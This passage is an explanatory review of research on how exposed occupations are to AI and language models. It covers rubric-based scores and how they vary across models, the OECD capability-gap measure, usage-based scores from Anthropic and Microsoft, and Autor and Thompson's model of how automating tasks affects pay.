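E1 work pays no better than average, and two thirds of it is routine cognitive work, the kind Autor, Levy and Murnane had found computers taking over decades earlier. E2 work pays better, and 70 percent of it is nonroutine cognitive work. In 2023, the claim that language models mainly affect well-paid professionals therefore depended largely on the E2 ratings, which required raters to imagine software.

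### What the authors warned about

Eloundou and colleagues pointed out many of the weaknesses that other researchers later tested. Their human raters knew language models well but had experience of few occupations. They usually also didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations. GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the instructions and the examples.

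The researchers did not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology, and their measure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. They called the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expected actual time savings to be smaller than the labels implied. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) used a 25 percent threshold and British workers' own reports of their tasks. By that standard, nearly all British jobs had some exposure in 2023–24, but only a minority had a lot.

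Their most basic warning was that the analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks doesn't represent how people do most of their work. A list can leave out the judgment and relationships a job depends on, and the order in which people do the tasks.

As the scores spread, people often used them without these warnings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traced their use in academic, government and industry research and found that policy studies still relied on the 2023 figures. Before using the scores, researchers in Denmark and Britain had to translate American occupations into other classifications, and the Danish study could include only occupations with a clean match. Lund and colleagues also note that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who help build AI systems.

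The rubric is dated, because its examples of E2 include summarizing documents longer than 2,000 words and finding current facts on the internet, which ordinary chatbots can now do without extra software.

### Different models give different scores

Scores from the 2023 rubric can vary widely depending on which model applies it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply the rubric to identical tasks, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which summarizes their results, identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. It reports that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels.

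Scores for some occupations changed much more than the average. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10 percent exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50 percent according to GPT-5 and 80 percent according to Claude. Scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues think this is because such jobs depend on judgment and relationships that are hard to divide into tasks.

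The choice of model can also change what researchers conclude about jobs. In Yin and colleagues' comparison of counties, the estimated effect of exposure was significantly negative with one model's scores but positive and not statistically significant with another's. Yin slightly overstated the second result in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), writing that exposure predicted employment gains under one model. The reversal still matters because a researcher who used only one model would have missed it.

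Other researchers have found much better agreement using other rubrics. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models, and the three models' average scores were close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models rate Chinese job advertisements. The models' agreement on exposure to language models was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, and the results correlated at more than 0.7 with the 2023 scores.

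Two models' scores can be highly correlated even if their average exposure differs. If one model scores three jobs at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and another scores them at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, the correlation is perfect but the second average is three times the first. This could reconcile some of the findings, but it can't explain why the averages in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* were so close. Some of the instability probably comes from the 2023 rubric, which doesn't define what software is easy to imagine, so the standard can vary between models.

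Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that models' ratings reflect opinions common in their training text more than knowledge of how people work. If so, models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. Yin and her coauthors recommend that studies report results from several models, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Doing so would show where the models disagree, but it wouldn't reveal errors they share.

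### Cognitive work and AI exposure

A consistent score can still measure something other than what researchers want. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) compared three scores with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability 773 occupations require.

| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +0.85 | −0.91 |
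| Eloundou and colleagues (GPT-4) | +0.70 | −0.83 |
| Webb | +0.13 | not given |

The first two scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, even though the researchers built them in quite different ways. When Rai controlled for cognitive content, the link between exposure and pay turned from positive to negative for both scores. Controlling for Autor and Dorn's index of routine work made hardly any difference. Exposure seems to rise with pay mainly because jobs that require more cognitive ability pay better than manual ones.

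A score for exposure to text-handling software should be higher for jobs that involve reading and writing. This overlap becomes a problem when researchers use the score to detect AI's effects on employment, because anything else that changed office work at the same time could look like an effect of AI. Rai sensibly recommends controlling for cognitive content, but so much overlap may leave too little variation to measure an effect precisely.

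Webb's score avoids this problem but isn't necessarily a better measure of AI exposure. Rai found correlations of 0.03 between it and Felten's score and −0.03 between it and the GPT-4 score. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a higher but still modest correlation of 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's scores. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines five sources into one corrected score, which has a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings from GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 and 0.07 with Webb's score. A combined score will resemble whichever sources agree with each other, so this doesn't establish that Webb's score is the wrong one.

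### Why the scores often disagree

Frank and coauthors, whom Lund and colleagues cite, examined a decade of exposure scores and found that they correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another. Eloundou and colleagues had already seen some of this in their own data. Among occupations that were alike on the other measures, those with a higher Frey and Osborne probability had slightly lower exposure to language models. But earlier scores and pay together accounted for 60 to 71 percent of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

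Many of the disagreements arise because the scores cover different technologies. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) scores tasks for several kinds of automation, including the automation of physical work. Its overall measure correlated only 0.22 with the GPT-4 scores, but the part for systems like language models correlated 0.78. The correlation with Webb's score for robots was 0.05 for the overall measure and 0.72 for the part about physical work.

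A dishwasher can be highly exposed to robots and not at all to chatbots, so scores for the two kinds of exposure need not agree. The gap between Webb's AI score and Felten's is harder to justify, because both are supposed to measure exposure to AI in general.

Schaal's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although he used different criteria. He had a language model rate tasks on whether performance varies a lot between people, whether plenty of training data exists, how much unspoken knowledge the task requires, and how far the brain's efficiency exceeds that of AI. The correlation could mean that both methods identify the same work as suitable for AI, or that language models tend to rate office tasks highly whatever the criteria.

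### Weighting tasks by time

All the scores so far also depend on how researchers combine the tasks within an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers seemed surprisingly exposed when the score ignored how important each task was. Suppose the event planner's three E1 tasks take 10 percent of the working week, the four E2 tasks 30 percent and the three E0 tasks 60 percent. Weighted by time, β is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25, half its unweighted value.

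O\*NET records how often workers do many tasks but not how long each one takes. Bouquet and Sheffi converted the frequencies into occurrences per year and assumed that every occurrence takes equally long. A task that someone does every hour then counts eight times as much as one they do once a day, even if the hourly task is a short phone call and the daily one is a long report. They tested this assumption by recalculating the task shares with nonroutine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86 percent of the variation in the new shares when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56 percent when they took five times as long.

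Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations. They had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the one that takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that fit these comparisons and add up to a normal working day. The estimates still rely on a language model's judgment, but ranking two tasks is easier than estimating hours, and the researchers checked the results against data from workers in several occupations.

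Weighting tasks by time lowered exposure for most occupations, including massage therapists, but raised it for the most exposed ones. It also changed 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of the most exposed, replacing clerical jobs with analytical ones. Clerical tasks are often highly exposed but short, whereas an analyst may spend most of the day on research and writing. The researchers had relabeled the tasks with an updated prompt, so their list of 25 differs somewhat from the one in the 2023 paper.

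Estimated exposure across the economy is higher when tasks are weighted by pay instead of labor. In Bouquet and Sheffi's figures, E1 and E2 tasks together make up 57 percent of labor but 66 percent of pay. They divided each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the labor each takes, so the 66 percent figure doesn't show that employers pay more for the exposed tasks themselves.

### The 2026 index and the credit for missing software

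In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) released an index that other researchers can rerun as AI improves. Seven models that anyone can download rated 18,796 tasks using a rubric written for current chatbots, which can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. The models had to split each task into parts and choose the label that fit the part taking the most time. They also received relevant news and research passages and facts about working conditions in the occupation.

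Mouchel and colleagues published two versions. One averages the seven models' ratings equally, and the other gives more weight to models whose ratings better match recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

GPT-4 rated 13.5 percent of tasks E1 in 2023, and six of the seven new models gave that rating to a larger share. But the new models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the group that needs extra software or image capabilities, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent. How the new scores compare with GPT-4's therefore depends on how much weight this group gets. The next table shows how many million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

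| Credit for E2 | 2023 GPT-4 labels | New index, plain average | New index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

A credit of 0, 0.5 or 1 corresponds to α, β or ζ. With the 2023 labels, the number of highly exposed workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million depending on the credit, even if views of what AI can do stay the same. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right credit, because it expresses how much unbuilt software should count today. The new index is less sensitive to the choice, though the number of workers under the plain average still ranges from 13.9 million to 48.7 million.

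The information given to the models mattered almost as much. When the models had the passages, the facts about working conditions and the instruction to split up tasks, the plain average was above 0.5 for 39.0 million workers. Without all three, it was above 0.5 for 69.0 million. The researchers added the three together, so it isn't clear which one made the difference.

Some occupations' scores changed substantially in the version matched to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 with the 2023 labels to 0.21, and general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The new rubric treats in-person or real-time work as a serious obstacle, even if much of it involves words.

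Exposure still rises with pay. The table gives average exposure for the lowest- and highest-paid fifths of workers.

| Version | Lowest-paid fifth | Highest-paid fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 GPT-4 labels | 0.177 | 0.498 | 0.32 |
| New index, plain average | 0.127 | 0.493 | 0.37 |
| New index, matched to Claude use | 0.086 | 0.418 | 0.33 |

The highest-paid fifth was 4.9 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth in the last version, up from 2.8 times. Part of that increase reflects the kinds of workers who use Claude, since the ratio in the plain average is 3.9.

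### The OECD's capability gaps

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares what an occupation requires with what AI can do in nine areas, covering cognitive, social and physical capabilities, and does not consider time saved. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The OECD developed the scales behind this measure with more than 50 outside experts. When the OECD introduced them, each scale had five levels leading up to full human equivalence, and the experts placed AI at level 2 or 3 on all of them.

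In a simplified example, a job requires level 3 in language and level 4 in social interaction, and AI is at level 3 in both. The gap is 0 for language and 1 for social interaction. If AI later reaches level 4 in social interaction, researchers can change that one number and recalculate every occupation without relabeling thousands of tasks. But a mistake about AI's level in one area affects the estimate for every occupation that requires ability in that area.

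The OECD found the smallest gaps in administrative work and routine information processing, and the largest in jobs that require complex decisions, responsibility and an understanding of other people. This is closer to the older view, in which clerks were at greater risk than professionals. Much of the contrast with the 2023 scores is probably due to a difference in what is measured. Writing reports raises a manager's exposure under the 2023 rubric even if AI can't do the rest of the job, whereas the OECD's measure also takes account of the capabilities that AI lacks.

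InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports that the measure covers roughly 900 occupations and describes the results as identifying the workers who face the most immediate risk of displacement. The OECD claimed only to measure potential exposure, looking five to ten years ahead.

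## Anthropic's observed exposure (2026): measuring what people use AI for

The exposure scores for language models discussed so far depend on judgments about what AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used records of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to estimate how much of each occupation's work people were already doing with it. On this measure, called observed exposure, computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored zero.

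### From conversations to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Massenkoff and McCrory took the O\*NET tasks for around 800 occupations and treated a task as feasible if the 2023 labels from Eloundou and colleagues rate it as exposed.
2. They counted a feasible task as covered if enough work-related conversations in August and November 2025 matched it. If several tasks had nearly the same wording, they split the conversations among them.
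3. They gave a covered task full weight if people handed it over to Claude completely, and half weight if people worked through it with Claude. Requests that a firm's own software sends to Claude also raise a job's score.
4. They averaged the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

The table applies these steps to an invented bookkeeping clerk.

| Task | Share of week | Feasible? | Enough use? | How people use Claude | Adds to score |
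|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 30% | Yes | Yes | Hand it over | 0.30 |
| Reconciling the ledger | 20% | Yes | Yes | Work together | 0.10 |
| Preparing payroll | 20% | Yes | No | | 0 |
| Writing to late payers | 20% | Yes | Yes | Work together | 0.10 |
| Meeting the owner | 10% | No | | | 0 |

A language model could help with 90 percent of this clerk's work, but the observed exposure is 0.50.

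Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment calls, such as how much use is enough for a task to count and how much extra weight to give automated use. They report that occupations kept almost the same ranking under many choices. This supports the ranking but not the scores themselves, since a lower threshold for use could raise many scores without changing the ranking much.

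### Which jobs score high, and who holds them

The most exposed occupations after programmers are customer service representatives (70 percent), data entry keyers (67 percent), medical records specialists (67 percent) and market research analysts (65 percent), according to the published scores analyzed in *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026). Only 67 of 756 occupations scored above 30 percent. The median was zero, so at least half of the occupations had no measurable exposure, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

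Those occupations employ only 30 percent of workers, so they tend to be small. This may partly reflect the method, because a task that few people do will generate few conversations even if they all use Claude for it, making it less likely to reach the threshold.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the most exposed quarter with those in occupations that scored zero, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. About 17 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. Observed exposure therefore rises with pay, as the 2023 scores do.

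### The gap between possible and actual use

In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 labels imply that language models could speed up 94 percent of the work, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. Anthropic presents the difference as room for use to grow as AI improves and spreads. But part of the difference comes from how the score is calculated. If people used Claude for all of the feasible work but always worked through it together with Claude, observed exposure would be only 47 percent, because that kind of use gets half weight. The score also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot.

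Some feasible tasks may be missing from the usage data because of legal limits, the need for special software, or the time it takes to check the results. For example, under the 2023 labels, authorizing drug refills is a task a chatbot could speed up. Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

The 2023 labels also overstate exposure for some tasks. They classify firefighters' radio reports to their superiors as work that a chatbot alone could speed up, and lawyers' presentations to juries as work that a chatbot with additional software could speed up. Mouchel and colleagues list both among the tasks that score about zero on their newer index and for which they found no Claude use. More time for adoption is unlikely to close that part of the gap.

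Still, the labels predict use well overall. GPT-4 labeled only 13.5 percent of tasks as ones that a chatbot alone could speed up, but those tasks accounted for 68 percent of Claude use. Tasks labeled as not exposed accounted for 3 percent. Observed exposure leaves out that 3 percent because it counts only tasks labeled as feasible.

Anthropic's later study of physical work, *What work can robots do?* (2026), returns to measuring capability. It estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that about 80 percent of all working time is exposed to robots or language models. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

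### Microsoft's score from Copilot conversations

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft had already built an occupation score from chatbot use. They analyzed about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and matched them to 332 work activities that many occupations share. A conversation about writing an advertisement can therefore count toward every job that involves writing advertisements. Anthropic instead matched conversations to tasks that mostly belong to one occupation.

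Tomlinson and colleagues also separated what the user wanted from what the AI did. Someone who asks how to fix a printer is repairing equipment, while the AI is explaining technical details. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap at all. They calculated a score for each side and averaged the two.

An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. Its contribution to an occupation's score is

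importance to the occupation × completion rate × scope

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a language model judged that the AI finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose writing makes up half of an event planner's job by importance, with a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5. Writing then adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the planner's score. Answering inquiries makes up 30 percent of the job, with a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.4, and adds 0.11. Setting up rooms falls below the minimum and adds nothing, so the total score is 0.31.

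The Microsoft and Anthropic scores agree on much of the broad ranking. Customer service and computer work score high on both, and most manual work scores low. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the Microsoft score and the 2023 score. But interpreters, writers and sales representatives rank near the top of the Microsoft score, and its correlation with pay is only 0.13. On that score, retail sales workers averaged 0.30, about the same as computer occupations at 0.29, while home health aides and nursing assistants averaged 0.04.

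Anthropic's 47 percent pay gap looks much larger partly because it compares only the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have zero exposure. People also use the two products for different work, and they use Claude especially heavily for coding, which is well paid.

The Bing Copilot data are old, and Tomlinson and colleagues say that models have improved dramatically since 2024. The data also included many conversations unrelated to work, because they came from a free chatbot open to anyone. In a follow-up, *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied M365 Copilot, which people use almost exclusively for work.

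### OpenAI's study, and the problem of matching chats to tasks

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT also matched work-related messages to O\*NET activities, but it didn't produce exposure scores for occupations. In nearly every occupation, the most common activities were recording information and making decisions or solving problems. Even among educators, recording information ranked ahead of teaching, the economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025). This suggests that ChatGPT helps with similar parts of many jobs, which is closer to Microsoft's findings than to Anthropic's.

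It may also suggest that chats are hard to match to specific jobs. Bick and colleagues compared the task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with their own survey of workers, and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. When a lawyer edits a contract, for example, the matching O\*NET task is drafting legal documents. But the software that classifies the chat usually can't identify the user as a lawyer, so it assigns the generic task.

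This error affects occupation scores because it counts everyone's editing toward the few occupations that list the generic task, and it may make the lawyer's own task appear unused. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat data, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

The survey has limits too. Bick and colleagues showed each worker only the ten most important activities for their occupation, and people may not notice AI that is built into other software. Chat data also count conversations, while the survey counts people, so a programmer who uses Claude all day has far more weight in the chat data. The two would therefore disagree somewhat even if both were accurate. But only the survey includes workers who don't use AI, who still made up 55 percent of workers in May 2026.

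### Who uses the product

A more basic objection is that chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that a score based on conversations mixes up what AI can do in an occupation with how many people in that occupation use the product. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of American jobs but produced 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but produced 0.7 percent of conversations.

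Suppose AI can do half the work of a market analyst and half the work of a claims clerk, and each occupation has 100,000 workers. Twenty percent of the analysts use Claude, but only two percent of the clerks do, perhaps because their employers block it. Each user has the same number of conversations.

| | Analysts | Clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claude users | 20,000 | 2,000 |
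| Share of the two groups' conversations | 91% | 9% |
| Share of conversations ÷ share of workers | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| Score weighted by conversations | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Score after correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted score multiplies the share of work AI can do by the ratio in the fourth row, which makes the analysts look ten times as exposed as the clerks. Yin and Ogut's correction divides by the same ratio, which removes all of the distortion here because users in both occupations bring all of their feasible tasks to Claude in the same proportions. If they didn't, some of the distortion would remain.

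Yin and Ogut applied this correction to a score they describe as Massenkoff and McCrory's. The original report had found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship, which seemed to be an argument for usage data. In Yin and Ogut's version, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed had projected growth 0.70 points lower, and the correction reduced the gap to 0.38 points. When they replaced the score with the share of workers who reported using AI at work in Bick and colleagues' survey, occupations with more use had faster projected growth.

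The correction doesn't quite fit Anthropic's score, though. Yin and Ogut describe the score as weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, but Massenkoff and McCrory say they set a minimum amount of use. Once a task passes the minimum, more conversations don't raise its score. If the minimum in the example were the number of conversations that 5,000 users produce, the analysts would score 0.50 with fully automated use and the clerks would score zero. The clerks' score would still be wrong, and the correction couldn't fix it because zero divided by 0.18 is zero.

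Yin and Ogut also seem to have used a different score from the one Anthropic published. Customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's published scores, so they could not have risen 145 places after the correction, as Yin and Ogut report. Office clerks and cashiers also moved to the top. Dividing by an occupation's share of conversations and multiplying by its share of workers favors large occupations, so cashiers may rank high because there are so many of them, even if AI can do little of their work.

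The objection still holds, because whether a task reaches a minimum amount of use also depends on who the users are. Yin and Ogut's figures for how much the bias matters are less certain.

Yin and Ogut found other evidence that the user base matters. Their estimates of AI's effect on employment had opposite signs depending on whether they used consumer conversations with Claude or requests from firms' software, although the estimates based on firms' requests were not statistically significant. They attribute the difference to the occupations that each service reaches. But firms' software also sends different kinds of requests from those people type into a chat window, so occupation may not be the whole explanation.

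Scores can change over time for similar reasons. Between the first Claude data, from December 2024, and the data from February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. During that period, Anthropic released better models and launched Claude Code, a programming tool that probably brought in more programmers, so the change could reflect both new users and new abilities.

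Low use is especially hard to interpret when researchers want to identify workers at risk. A clerk may be absent from the data because AI can't do the job, because the employer forbids using AI, or because the employer has already replaced the clerk with another company's software. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data show how AI helps its users better than they show whom it replaces.

### What outsiders can check

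Anthropic and Microsoft are measuring the use of products they sell, and both have a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects on work. Anthropic publishes its scores for tasks and occupations, along with a dashboard of Claude use that was last updated in June 2026. Since O\*NET and the 2023 labels are also public, outsiders can try other weights, compare the scores with surveys and look for odd results.

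Outsiders can't read the conversations, for good privacy reasons, so they have to trust Anthropic's software to identify each conversation's task and whether it was for work. Microsoft also withholds its conversations, but it tested its classification against human labels for 195 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the software and people was about 0.40. People often can't tell which activity a chat belongs to either, and agreement among them was about 0.51.

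OpenAI has published less detailed usage data than Anthropic, so *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) combined ChatGPT data for 41 broad activities with Claude data for 17,659 tasks. Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's score for ChatGPT users from data on 41 broad activities. Doing so would be one of the most direct ways to find out how much the choice of product affects the score.

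## Autor and Thompson (2025): why automating tasks can raise or lower pay

Exposure scores measure how much of a job AI could do or already does, but they don't separate the hard parts of the job from the easy ones. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which parts machines take over. Pay can rise in one occupation and fall in another even when both lose the same share of their tasks.

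Autor and Thompson use two kinds of American clerk as their example. In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and looked for discrepancies. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Both jobs included a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so the three-group wage model and most other models would predict similar effects on both.

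| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

After inflation, pay rose 39 percent for accounting clerks and fell 13 percent for inventory clerks, who had started out better paid. Employment fell for accounting clerks and rose for inventory clerks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) say that accounting clerks' work became more selective and specialized, while inventory clerks' work became easier to enter but paid less.

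### How expertise keeps people out of a job

Expertise is knowledge or competence that a task requires and that few workers have. A crossing guard and an air traffic controller both keep traffic from colliding, but most people could soon learn the guard's job and few could do the controller's. Median pay is $36,370 a year for the guard and $137,380 for the controller, according to the lecture slides of Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*

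Their model has three main assumptions:

1. Expertise is like a ladder. Someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the reverse.
2. Everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for.
3. Once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it.

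Every occupation also has some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines can't.

In the invented example below, each task requires a level of expertise from 0 to 10. Workers' expertise is spread evenly over the same range, so 10 percent of them have a level of at least 9 and 80 percent have at least 2. The two jobs each consist of four tasks that take equal time. In both jobs, software takes over calculating prices, which requires level 5.

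| | Accounting clerk | Inventory clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the four tasks | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| Share of tasks automated | 25% | 25% |
| Average level, before and after | 7.0, then 7.7 | 2.5, then 1.7 |
| Hardest task left for a person, before and after | 9, then 9 | 5, then 2 |
| Workers who qualify, before and after | 10%, then 10% | 50%, then 80% |

Calculating prices is the accounting clerk's easiest task and the inventory clerk's hardest. When software takes over this task, each accounting clerk can handle a third more accounts in the same time. If the price of the service falls by 10 percent, each accounting clerk brings in 20 percent more money (1.33 × 0.9 = 1.2), and any of the extra that the firm doesn't spend on software can go toward pay. Inventory clerks also get more done, but another 30 percent of the workforce can now compete for their jobs, which pushes their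 pay down toward that of other jobs anyone can do.

In the full model, machines start with the easiest expert tasks and work upward. Let φ be the difficulty of an occupation's hardest task and I the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do. While I is below φ, pay in the occupation rises as machines improve, because they make its workers more productive. When I reaches φ, anyone can do the remaining tasks, so pay drops at once to the level of other unskilled jobs and employment jumps. Total output always rises in the model, but some workers always end up worse off.

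The model explains the results for inventory clerks better than those for accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson write that when a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for it. That doesn't follow from their first two assumptions, because anyone who held the old job could already do its hardest task. In the example, 10 percent of workers qualify both before and after the easy tasks are automated. In the formal model, employment in such an occupation stays constant, so it falls only relative to employment in the occupations that have just opened up.

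The number of accounting clerks fell by half a million, so something else must have contributed. Firms may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative, but they rule it out in their model by assuming that demand always grows enough to keep the more productive workers busy.

### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson inferred each task's expertise from the vocabulary of its official description. People tend to use a specialist word when it saves a long explanation and the listener will know it. An economist might say "elasticity" to a colleague but explain the idea in ordinary words to a stranger. Officials write task descriptions for job seekers and mostly avoid jargon, so when they use a word like "conduit" for an electrician's task, it is probably hard to replace.

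The measure starts from an index of how common each word is:

index = 10 × (log₁₀(U) + 4)

U is the number of times the word appears per million words of school and college texts, reduced if it appears in only a few subjects. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "color" is about a thousand times as common. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100 so that rarer words score higher. They average the word scores within each task, then the task scores within each occupation. They also adjust some scores using a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know, because a word like "mop" is fairly rare in print but hardly technical.

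Occupations with expertise scores one standard deviation higher paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. After controlling for workers' education, the differences were 14 and 17 log points.

But individual scores can be badly wrong. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Putting inspection stickers on cars scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average occupation, while creating bioinformatics tools scores only 0.3. This is probably because Autor and Thompson left out words missing from their word guide, which dates from 1995. Executives' tasks also score low because officials describe them in vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Among managers, higher scores go with slightly lower pay.

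To measure change, Autor and Thompson also had to match tasks in the 1977 DOT with those in the 2018 O\*NET. The two sources rarely word the same task identically, so the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted two descriptions as the same task if their numbers were similar enough, and set the cut-off after checking 600 matches by hand. The matching showed, for example, that file clerks lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

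One doubtful score can also change an occupation's result considerably, as it did for file clerks. Losing old tasks raised their average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations, but the single new task lowered it by 0.28. That task scores nearly five standard deviations below average because its description uses very common words. Random errors like this usually hide a relationship rather than create one, so they cast more doubt on the figures for particular occupations than on the overall pattern.

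### Pay and employment from 1980 to 2018

Autor and Thompson compared changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment across 303 occupations. The table shows the difference in pay and employment growth per decade associated with each kind of task change, holding the other kind constant.

| Change in the occupation per decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | About 1.8% higher | About 5% lower |
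| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3.3% higher | About 14% higher |

Gaining expertise and gaining tasks both went with higher pay, but employment tended to rise with added tasks and fall with added expertise. Autor and Thompson interpret extra tasks as a rise in demand for the occupation's work, and extra expertise as a fall in the supply of people who can do it. The pay results also held when they analyzed lost and gained tasks separately. Pay grew faster in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones.

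Changes in expertise are related to pay growth, but they account for only about 4 percent of the variation that remains after controlling for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The data also can't distinguish raises and pay cuts for individual workers from changes in who holds the job, so inventory clerks who stayed may not have taken a pay cut.

These comparisons don't establish that automation caused the changes, so Autor and Thompson ran another test using routine tasks. They had GPT-4.1 label every task and found that the routine share fell from 50 percent in 1977 to 32 percent in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how much its average expertise would change if all of its 1977 routine tasks disappeared. This prediction uses only the 1977 descriptions, so later events couldn't affect it.

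Pay grew more slowly in occupations that stood to lose expertise and faster in those that stood to gain it, by similar amounts. This helps explain why pay did not fall consistently in routine occupations even as their employment shrank. The routine tasks were the hard part of the job in some of those occupations and the easy part in others.

The same test gives much weaker support for the employment prediction. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had essentially no relationship with employment. A strong negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations: telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and office machines. They dropped these four because employment in them had fallen the most, and excluding cases based on their outcome can distort a result.

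Autor and Thompson respond that their model assumes every job keeps some tasks only people can do, which was hardly true of telephone operators. But nobody can tell in advance which occupations will end up like telephone operators. The test also leaves out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because GPT-4.1 labeled all their tasks routine, leaving no other tasks to measure.

### Job postings in 39 countries

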